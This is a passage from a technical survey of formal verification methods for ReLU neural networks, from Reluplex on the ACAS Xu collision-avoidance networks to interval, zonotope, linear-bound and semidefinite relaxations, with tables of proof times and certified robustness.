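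The verbal descriptions cover far more cases than the formal versions do. The description of property 6 covers any intruder that is "sufficiently far away", but the formal version requires a distance of 12,000 to 62,000 feet, a direction at least 40 degrees away from straight ahead, and a heading in the same 0.005-radian range as in property 5. That range is less than a thousandth of the full circle, so the property does not cover an equally distant intruder crossing at a right angle. Property 7 is much broader, allowing every direction and heading, all distances up to 60,760 feet, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second for both aircraft.

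### Why simulation did not settle the matter

The original table has 120 million entries, and the system uses the nearest grid point for any state in between. A computer could therefore, in principle, check every entry and find every advisory that the table can give for a single exact state. A network can't be checked this way because it computes new scores between the grid points, so agreement with the table on the grid does not guarantee sensible advice elsewhere. Each of the 45 networks was trained on about 2.7 million grid points, which in five dimensions is an average of only 19 values per variable.

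The large single network chose a different advisory from the table in about 2% of the states on the grid, or roughly 2.4 million of them. Its good results in simulation show that these differences did little harm on average, but not that every one was harmless.

Simulated encounters are useful for comparing how often two systems fail, but they can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in one encounter in ten million, 1.5 million independently chosen encounters have an 86% chance of missing it, and even ten million have a 37% chance. Katz and colleagues therefore considered 1.5 million simulations insufficient to prove that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour, and Julian and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their larger test. The 2018 paper called the use of neural networks in certified, safety-critical avionics unprecedented and suggested Reluplex as a possible route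 to certification.

### An early prototype

The published ACAS Xu standard uses lookup tables, not the 45 networks. Its second volume, EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020), describes the system's algorithms. The volume's scope statement refers readers elsewhere for "the process of optimizing the lookup tables" and does not mention neural networks. The standard system also gives advice to climb or descend, which the 45 networks do not. RTCA (2024), EUROCAE's American counterpart, planned a revision for June 2026, but the changes it listed concern flight near airports.

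Researchers have nevertheless kept using the prototype, which was still a benchmark at VNN-COMP in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. Bak and Tran (2022) pointed out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* that most of this research verifies the networks on their own, not the flights that result from their advice.

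## Reluplex: the first proofs on a realistic controller, 2017

To check the ten properties, Katz and colleagues needed a solver that could handle 300 ReLUs. Earlier proofs had only covered networks with up to about 20 hidden neurons. They built one and called it Reluplex, combining ReLU with simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs.

### Why plain case splitting fails

The obvious method is to solve one linear program for each activation pattern, meaning each combination of active ReLUs (which pass their input on) and inactive ones (which output zero). With up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a computer that solved a billion linear programs per second would need more than 10⁷³ years.

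A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a SAT solver, which handles true-or-false choices, with a second solver that checks whether the arithmetic is consistent with those choices. A user can encode each ReLU as an "or" between its active and inactive cases. The solver can then discard some combinations of cases without trying them, but Katz and colleagues found that the number of cases still grew exponentially in practice, so the method worked only for very small networks.

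### A problem as hard as 3-SAT

Katz and colleagues also argued that no algorithm is likely to avoid this growth on every network, because deciding whether a network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

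The argument starts from 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. It asks whether one can choose true or false for each variable so that a formula like this comes out true:

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)

Each bracket is a clause with three entries, and every clause needs at least one true entry. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such formula into a ReLU network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The network consists of small standard parts, or gadgets:

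- "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 0 if all three entries are 0, and exactly 1 if one, two or three of them are 1.
- The output adds up all the clauses. It equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

Any input that makes the output reach that number therefore solves the formula. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and so for every problem in NP.

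A network accepts any real number as input, and linear constraints cannot restrict an input to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues therefore added another gadget for each input x, which computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and believed this would force x to be close to 0 or 1.

The gadget does not force its input to be close to 0 or 1, as Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. For x = 2ε it outputs 0, which the requirement allows, and every other x from 0 to 1 also passes. This breaks the construction, because if every input is ½, every entry is ½ whether or not it is negated, so the three entries of each clause add up to 1.5 and each clause outputs 1. The network would then report a solution for every formula, including contradictory ones.

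Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

and required it to equal 0. The expression is the distance of x from ½, minus ½, so on the whole number line it is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues repaired their own gadget in a later version of their paper by also requiring its output to be at least ε/2.

The other half of the proof, that the problem belongs to NP, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used a counterexample as the evidence for a "yes", since one can check it by running the network. But they had not shown that some counterexample can always be written with few enough digits to check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active. Given the list, one can use linear programming to check in polynomial time whether a matching counterexample exists. In a longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*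 (2022), they also derived the missing limit on the number of digits from a standard theorem about linear programs.

They had never doubted that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, and they went on to strengthen the result. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It also remains NP-hard if all weights and biases come from just three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Using shallow networks or simple weights therefore doesn't make the problem tractable in general. Limiting the number of ReLUs does, at least in theory, because a fixed number of ReLUs has a fixed number of patterns of active and inactive units.

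If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network. A particular network may still be easy to verify. The reduction uses networks built to encode logic puzzles, whereas the ACAS Xu networks were trained to imitate a table of costs and weren't designed to be difficult. SAT solvers face the same worst case and still solve many large practical problems. But Sälzer and Lange note that ordinary networks easily meet the conditions under which hardness can occur, so we can't assume that real networks are easy to verify. Their difficulty has to be measured by experiment. In early experiments, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, found networks with many narrow layers generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones.

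### Simplex with ReLUs

Simplex decides whether a set of linear equations has a solution in which every variable stays within given bounds. It keeps a current value for every variable and a list of equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of others, called non-basic. The algorithm has two operations:

- An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. The equations therefore always hold, but some values may be out of bounds.
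- A pivot solves an equation for one of its non-basic variables, which makes that variable basic and the old basic variable non-basic. This is necessary because simplex can change a basic variable only indirectly.

If all values are within bounds, they are a solution. If a basic variable is out of bounds and none of the non-basic variables in its equation has room to move it back, no solution exists.

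A ReLU does not fit into this scheme because it is not linear. Katz and colleagues represented each ReLU by two variables. The backward variable b is the ReLU's input and appears in the equations for the previous layer, and the forward variable f is its output and appears in the equations for the next layer. In a real network, f always equals ReLU(b). Reluplex temporarily allows f to differ from ReLU(b), just as simplex temporarily allows variables to be out of bounds.

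The search first brings all variables within their bounds. It then looks for a pair in which f does not equal ReLU(b) and repairs it by changing either b to match f or f to ReLU(b), pivoting first if the variable to be changed is basic. If the repair pushes other variables out of bounds or breaks another pair, the process continues.

Some pairs break again after every repair. When Reluplex has repaired the same pair five times, it splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. Katz and colleagues chose the number five by experiment. Within each case the ReLU is linear and needs no further repairs, so the search ends, at the latest, after splitting on every ReLU. Reluplex is therefore complete, at least in exact arithmetic. Kuper and colleagues call this approach lazy because the solver postpones each "or", which it may never need to resolve.

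The example that Katz and colleagues give has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂

The query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. The answer is yes, because y equals x for all these inputs, but Reluplex has to find that answer by search. It rewrites each equation with an extra variable that must be zero, for example a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂, and starts with every variable at 0.

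| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y, then f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not ReLU(b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ is not −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

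In the first step, updating y to 0.5 also makes a₃ equal to 0.5, although it must be 0. Since a₃ is basic, Reluplex pivots it with f₁, which gives f₁ = y − f₂ − a₃. Now a₃ is non-basic and an update can return it to 0, which raises f₁ to 0.5. The later steps follow the same pattern. At the end, ReLU(−0.5) = 0 agrees with f₂, so x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex found it without splitting, while plain case splitting might have needed up to four linear programs.

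### Settling ReLUs without a split

A series of repairs can find a counterexample, but to prove a property the solver has to exclude every case. Reluplex does much of this by tightening bounds. A basic variable can be no larger than the value its equation in the tableau gives when every variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and every variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. Swapping the upper and lower bounds gives a lower bound for the basic variable. If the new bounds show that a ReLU's input is never negative, or never positive, the ReLU is linear and the solver doesn't have to split it into two cases.

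This is enough to prove that the output y of the toy network from the first section never exceeds 2.5. In that network, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), where z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and both inputs are between −1 and 1. Suppose that y is above 2.5. Neither z₁ nor z₂ can exceed 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and the other must therefore output more than 0.5. Both ReLUs are then active, so y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁. But 2x₁ is at most 2, which is a contradiction, and the proof is complete without checking the four activation patterns separately.

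Standard simplex programs tighten bounds sparingly because tightening takes time. Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile to tighten them after every pivot, with a more thorough round every few thousand pivots. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the new bounds to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

When bounds contradict each other, Reluplex can also identify which earlier split caused the contradiction. Suppose Reluplex has made eight nested splits and finds a variable whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If the fifth split already caused the conflict, the solver can abandon the sixth, seventh and eighth without trying their other cases. SAT solvers have long used this technique, called conflict analysis.

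Reluplex can take another shortcut when a ReLU's input can be negative only by a tiny amount. It ignores the negative values and treats the ReLU as active. Any counterexample it then finds is real, but if it finds none, the property remains unproven, because a counterexample could exist among the ignored values.

### Reluplex against general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. They ran eight queries on two of the ACAS Xu networks to check whether some output could reach a given value, and allowed four hours per query.

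| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVC4 | 0 | |
| Z3 | 0 | |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

The SMT solvers had no built-in support for ReLUs and calculated with exact fractions, which is slow. Gurobi quickly solved the queries that didn't require splitting into cases, but ran out of time on the rest.

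The answer to all eight queries was yes, so the comparison measured only how fast the solvers find an input, not how fast they prove that none exists. The encoding for Gurobi also used a "very large" constant instead of real bounds on each neuron. Results from another solver, described below, suggest that better bounds would have helped Gurobi considerably.

### The ten properties

The main experiment covered 171 combinations of a property and a network. Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out in 5. Excluding the timeouts, the runs took about ten days of computing.

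| Property | Result | Total time in seconds | Splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | Proved on 1 network | 463 | 88,388 |
| 2 | Violated on 35 networks | 82,419 | 284,515 |
| 3 | Proved on 42 networks | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4 | Proved on 42 networks | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Proved | 19,355 | 58,914 |
| 6 | Proved | 180,288 | 548,496 |
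| 7 | Timed out | | |
| 8 | Violated | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Proved | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Proved | 19,944 | 88,520 |

Each proof of property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. The maximum depth of nested splits for this property averaged 47 across the networks, so Reluplex never had to split on most of the 300 ReLUs along any one path. Times varied widely between properties. Properties 3 and 4, which concern an intruder close ahead, have small input sets, and all 84 proofs together took just over 11 hours. The single proof of property 6 took 50 hours. Reluplex could not solve property 7, which allows every direction and heading.

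Property 2 requires only that "clear of conflict" not be ranked the worst of the five advisories, yet it failed on 35 of the 36 networks to which it applies. Katz and colleagues judged the violations acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get another turn advisory even when the intruder is far away. This explains why one turn advisory might score better than "clear of conflict", but it is less obvious why all four turn advisories should.

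At least 31 networks satisfy property 1 but violate property 2, which covers the same inputs. Their score for "clear of conflict" never exceeds 1,500 on these inputs, but for some inputs it is the worst of the five scores and the network recommends a turn. Property 1, which the longest series of proofs in the experiment established, therefore matters little to a pilot.

Property 8 produced a more useful counterexample, an input for which the network advised neither "clear of conflict" nor "weak left". The network's advice for that input differed from the original table's. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining.

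All of these results depend on floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. Exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues kept floating point and had Reluplex measure the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots. If the error exceeded 10⁻⁶, Reluplex rebuilt the tableau from the original equations. They acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness, so the 130 proofs hold only if rounding never led the solver to a wrong conclusion.

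### Robustness of the advisories

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks. They picked five inputs arbitrarily and checked whether the advisory stayed the same when each of the five measurements changed by up to ε. The table gives each answer and the time it took in seconds.

| Input | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
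| 1 | Robust (57) | Robust (609) | Not robust (24) | Not robust (239) | Not robust (135) |
| 2 | Robust (5) | Robust (57) | Robust (285) | Robust (1,167) | Robust (5,880) |
| 3 | Robust (1) | Robust (53) | Robust (99) | Robust (436) | Robust (863) |
| 4 | Robust (7) | Robust (656) | Not robust (1,168) | Not robust (977) | Not robust (2) |
| 5 | Robust (6) | Robust (221) | Robust (1,331) | Robust (4,344) | Robust (14,560) |

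For inputs 1 and 4, the distance to the nearest input with a different advisory is between 0.025 and 0.05, and further queries could narrow this range arbitrarily. Proof time rises steeply with ε. For input 5, it grew from six seconds to four hours as ε increased tenfold, since a larger box leaves more ReLUs that can be either active or inactive.

The right advice has to change somewhere between a safe encounter and a dangerous one, so a change of advisory is not always a fault. Katz and colleagues therefore expected engineers to set the acceptable ε separately for each input. To find more natural regions, Gopinath and colleagues grouped known inputs with the same correct advisory into clusters, then used Reluplex to check whether the network gives a particular wrong advisory anywhere in the region around a cluster.

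Reluplex can also test a global form of robustness, which requires that any two nearby inputs get similar scores. The query contains two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and it covers the whole input space instead of a small box. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

### Planet and Marabou

Ehlers (2017) presented another solver, Planet, in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Reluplex postpones splitting ReLUs into active and inactive cases, whereas Planet uses a SAT solver to choose between these cases from the start. Before each new choice, Planet solves a linear program to check whether the choices made so far can still lead to a violation.

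For the ReLUs that are still undecided, this linear program uses a relaxation. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output d has to satisfy

d ≥ 0, d ≥ z, d ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These three inequalities describe a triangle that contains the bent graph of the ReLU and some other points. If the relaxed linear program has no solution, Planet can drop every combination that includes the current choices. It also looks for a smaller group of these choices that already conflict, because a smaller group rules out more combinations. Bunel and colleagues note that the triangle is a tighter relaxation than the one in Reluplex. Unlike Reluplex, Planet also supported max-pooling, an operation common in image networks that passes on the largest of several values.

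Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The general-purpose solvers Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical on their own. When he added the triangle constraints to their input, both improved greatly, and Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries. General-purpose solvers had apparently done so badly until then partly because their input included too little information about the network.

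He also applied Planet to a network that classified 95% of MNIST test digits correctly. For one image of a 3, Planet proved in under two minutes that changing each non-border pixel by up to 8% could not make the network classify it as a 4. For changes of up to 12%, it found no answer in four hours. The 8% proof is weaker than local robustness because it excludes only one of the nine wrong digits.

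In another test, Ehlers used Planet to search for any image that the network would classify as a 2 by a given margin over every other digit. Planet found images for margins of 20 and 30 and proved in less than five minutes that none exists for a margin of 50, but it ran out of time for 35. Pulina and Tacchella had also found with their robot arm that the hardest queries are those close to the point where the answer changes.

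Planet's proofs come with a caveat similar to Reluplex's, because Planet calculated in floating-point arithmetic and its only protection against rounding errors was a fixed safety margin of 0.0001.

Marabou, a new tool from the same group, replaced the Reluplex prototype in 2019. It keeps the strategy of repairing first and splitting later, but works with any piecewise-linear activation function. It also has its own simplex program, because exchanging data with an external one had slowed Reluplex down. Marabou tightens bounds by using the layered structure of the network, which Reluplex did not use. If a query takes too long, Marabou can divide the input set into smaller parts, allow more time for each, and run them on several processors at once.

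Later versions were also used outside aviation. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes how researchers used the tool to detect infinite loops in the behaviour of a robot navigation system. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that Marabou entered 11 benchmarks in the yearly competition, including two sets of image classifiers and the ACAS Xu networks.

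## Faster but looser: bounding the output instead of computing it, 2017 to 2019

Reluplex and Planet compute exact answers, which can take hours even for a few hundred ReLUs. Between 2017 and 2019 several research groups verified much larger image classifiers by approximating the set of outputs that the allowed inputs can produce. They computed a larger set with a simpler shape that is certain to contain the exact one. As with Pulina and Tacchella's boxes, a proof about the larger set also holds for the network, but a violation may be spurious, so the verifier then has to return "unknown".

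These methods are therefore sound but incomplete, and how often they return "unknown" depends on the shape chosen. The toy network from the first section shows how the shapes differ. The true range of its output y is 0 to 2, and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

### Intervals

The simplest shape is a box, which records only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Suppose that each number hⱼ entering a layer lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. The weighted sum zᵢ is largest when every hⱼ with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every hⱼ with a negative weight is at its lower limit:

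upper limit of zᵢ = Σ max(Wᵢⱼ, 0)·uⱼ + Σ min(Wᵢⱼ, 0)·lⱼ + bᵢ

Swapping lⱼ and uⱼ gives the lower limit. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between the ReLU of the lower limit and the ReLU of the upper limit. Interval bound propagation repeats these two steps for each layer and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

In the toy network, z₁ and z₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2. This gives an upper bound of 4 on y, twice the true maximum. z₁ reaches 2 only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, where z₂ is 0, and z₂ reaches 2 only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where z₁ is 0. The box bounds z₁ and z₂ separately, so it includes the impossible case in which both are 2. In a deep network, each layer starts from the oversized box of the layer before and adds its own error.

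### Zonotopes

A more precise shape has to represent how neurons depend on each other. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues at ETH Zurich did this in *AI2* (2018) using abstract interpretation, a theory that computer scientists had used for decades to prove facts about ordinary programs by running them on whole sets of values. General polyhedra are very precise, but the number of constraints needed to describe them can grow exponentially, so *AI2* mainly used zonotopes, which are restricted polyhedra.

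A zonotope writes every value in the network as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms:

value = c + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … where each e lies between −1 and 1

Different neurons share error terms. In the toy network, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂. If e₂ rises, z₁ rises and z₂ falls by the same amount. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) form a diamond with half the area of the square that intervals give. The diamond is exact because a zonotope loses no precision under weighted sums.

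The loss comes from the ReLUs. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. One can enclose the bent graph of the ReLU in a band between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l), and describe the position within the band by a new error term. For l = −2 and u = 2 the slope is ½ and the band is 1 high, which gives

ReLU(z₁) = ½z₁ + ½ + ½e₃

ReLU(z₂) = ½z₂ + ½ + ½e₄

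Adding these gives y = 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄, so y lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is better than the 4 from intervals, but the lower limit is worse, because y can never be negative.

AI2 itself treated each ReLU as a choice between two cases and enclosed the results less precisely. The band comes from its successor, DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) credit this refinement for DeepZ significantly outperforming AI2.

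Gehr and colleagues evaluated AI2 on 20 networks with up to 53,000 neurons. Some were convolutional networks, in which each layer slides a small set of weights across the image. This is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix that repeats the same weights in many rows, so the methods for ordinary layers also apply.

In one example, AI2 took an image of an 8 in which 84 pixels had a brightness above 0.915, and let each of them take any higher value up to the maximum of 1. With 64-bit numbers, this allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images. A single zonotope represents them all exactly, and passing it once through a convolutional network proved that the network classifies every image as an 8. But the other 700 pixels stayed fixed, so this property is much weaker than local robustness.

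Another example used the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every pixel by ε. At ε = 0.3, it made an undefended network classify a 0 as a 9. For a network trained to resist attacks, AI2 proved that the method fails on this image for every ε from 0 to 0.3. The proof covers only the images on one path away from the original, so it doesn't rule out attacks that leave that path.

DeepZ could handle full boxes around an image. Singh and colleagues report that for ε = 0.1 it reached a verification accuracy of 97% on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, taking 133 seconds on average. Zonotopes are still in use. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists the tool CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, a variant that can also describe non-convex sets.

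### Linear bounds

The two lines around a ReLU do not have to be parallel. Only unstable ReLUs, whose input can be negative or positive, need such lines at all. The graph of an unstable ReLU runs from the point (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u), and by convexity the straight line between the two end points never passes below it. This is the upper line of Planet's triangle:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

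For a lower bound, any line through the origin with a slope a between 0 and 1 works:

ReLU(z) ≥ a·z

a·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Planet used two lines of this kind as lower bounds, with slopes 0 and 1. Singh and colleagues kept only one in their 2019 system DeepPoly, because two lower bounds per neuron could make the number of constraints explode in the calculation that follows.

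That calculation is called backward substitution. To find an upper bound on an output, it goes through these steps:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each ReLU that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each one that has a negative weight by its lower line.
3. Replace the input of each ReLU by the weighted sum that defines it, and collect the terms.
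4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function A·x + c that is never below the output for any allowed input. On the box with radius ε around x₀, its maximum is A·x₀ + c + ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …), so the method needs no linear-programming solver. In the toy network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs, and the upper line is ½z + 1:

y ≤ (½z₁ + 1) + (½z₂ + 1) = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

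The terms with x₂ cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. The bound is still not good enough to prove that y stays below 2.5.

Singh and colleagues continue this example with a second hidden layer, which computes y and the difference w = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). The network then has two outputs, p = ReLU(y) + ReLU(w) + 1 and q = ReLU(w). The true maximum of p is 5; intervals give an upper bound of 7, and backward substitution gives 5.5. DeepPoly's separate bounds, p ≥ 1 and q ≤ 2, are too loose to prove that p is always greater than q. But in the difference p − q, the ReLU(w) terms cancel and leave ReLU(y) + 1, which is at least 1. For a classifier, it is therefore better to bound the margin between two classes directly than to bound each score separately.

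Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) developed essentially the same method, called CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For each neuron, both systems choose the slope of the lower line that minimises the area between the two lines. The area is ½u(u − l) with slope 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) with slope 1, so the better slope is 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 if it is smaller.

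Slopes 0 and 1 tie in the toy network. DeepPoly's rule then picks 0, which gives y ≥ 0, while CROWN's picks 1, which gives the weaker bound y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so later verifiers optimise the slopes.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived such bounds in 2018 from linear programming duality. Multiplying a linear program's constraints by suitable numbers and adding them up gives an upper bound on its optimum. Any valid multipliers give a correct bound, and the best ones give the exact optimum. Wong and Kolter computed reasonable multipliers in one backward pass through the network instead of searching for the best ones. Salman and colleagues showed that this pass is backward substitution in another form.

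### What linear bounds could prove

CROWN needs the limits l and u on a neuron's input before it can draw the lines for that neuron, and each layer's limits require a separate backward pass. For m layers of n neurons, the work grows as m²n³, which is steep but not exponential. The lines also change with ε, so no formula gives the largest radius CROWN can prove, and it searches for that radius by binary search, raising ε after a successful proof and lowering it after a failure.

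Zhang and colleagues measured this radius on 100 test images per network, leaving out misclassified images. The table gives the average radius for changes that would switch the network's output to the class with the second-highest score. The attack column gives the average size of the changes made by known attacks that succeeded, and the times are for one processor core.

| Network (layers × neurons) | Radius proved | Radius of attack | Seconds per image |
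| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0247 | 0.0856 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0211 | 0.1037 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0086 | 0.0864 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0095 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0077 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0015 | 0.0102 | 16 |

Reluplex could not finish on any of these networks in a reasonable time. CROWN's radii are also much larger than those from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, the method Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013. That method gave 0.0016 for the first network, about a fifteenth of CROWN's figure, and 0.00004 for the second, about a five-hundredth.

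The true distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between the two radii, which differ by a factor of 3.5 for the smallest network and 10 for the four-layer MNIST network. For CIFAR-10, the proved radii are also too small to be useful in practice. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adjacent values in a stored image differ by 1/255, or about 0.0039, which is more than twice the largest of these radii, so the box around a stored photograph contains no other stored photograph.

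Choosing the slope for each neuron made CROWN's radii in the table 9 to 25% larger than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that used parallel lines. CROWN also works for smooth activation functions such as the logistic function, where it replaces the ReLU's two lines with tangents and lines between two points on the curve. This added about 20% to the computing time.

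According to Salman and colleagues, DeepPoly computes numerically the same bounds as CROWN, so the table is also a fair guide to its precision. DeepPoly accounts for rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic, which its developers criticised Reluplex and Fast-Lin for not doing. They also used it to prove that a network's answer stays the same when someone rotates the image by any angle up to a limit, even after small changes to the pixels. One set of bounds for the whole range of angles was too imprecise, so they divided the range into small pieces and proved the property for each one separately.

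Linear bounds are still in use. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2026, and its developers describe it in the report by Ladner and colleagues as based on linear bound propagation.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang took a different approach in 2018, which keeps more information about how neurons in the same layer depend on each other. The output d of a ReLU with input z is the only number that satisfies

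d ≥ 0, d ≥ z, d(d − z) = 0

The last condition contains products of variables, which make the problem hard. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. The actual products always meet this requirement, and solvers can handle it efficiently for matrices of moderate size.

The toy network shows how products help. Let d₁ and d₂ be the outputs of the two ReLUs, s their sum and t their difference. Adding the equations d₁² = d₁z₁ and d₂² = d₂z₂ and rearranging gives

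½s² + ½t² = x₁s + x₂t

Since x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most s + |t|. The expression |t| − ½t² is never more than ½, so ½s² − s is at most ½. Then (s − 1)² ≤ 2, so the network's output y, which equals s, is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is the best bound that the semidefinite relaxation gives here, and it proves that y ≤ 2.5, which none of the methods above could do.

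The semidefinite relaxation's matrix can become very large because it has an entry for every pair of neurons. It would have about 7.8 billion entries for a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, like the one on which Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier semidefinite method by the same three researchers was limited to one hidden layer. Salman and colleagues point out that Planet's triangle relaxation can give tighter bounds than the semidefinite one, for instance when each layer has only one neuron.

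### The convex relaxation barrier

CROWN and DeepPoly use one lower line per neuron instead of the triangle relaxation's two, and they follow a fixed rule rather than searching for the best combination of constraints. To test whether better algorithms of this type could close the gap between proofs and attacks, Salman and colleagues computed the best result that any such algorithm could reach.

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a single ReLU between l and u, so no convex relaxation that uses only one neuron's input and output can be tighter. Salman and colleagues proved that methods based on lines, zonotopes or duality all share the same limit, the optimum of the linear program that uses a triangle for every unstable neuron. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and it does not apply to semidefinite relaxations.

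Computing the barrier exactly takes a lot of processor time because the triangles depend on the limits l and u. Finding the tightest limits requires solving linear programs for every neuron, layer by layer, before solving the final ones for the margins. At about 10 seconds per program, a network with 10,000 neurons would take roughly 11 days for ten images. Salman and colleagues solved around 100 million linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time.

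One experiment tested small networks, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, on the MNIST test set. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the method proves locally robust. The last column gives the share still classified correctly after projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps to increase the loss while staying within the box.

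| Training | ε | Wong and Kolter's bounds | Best linear program | Correct after attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 46.6% |
| With adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 84.1% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 86.6% |

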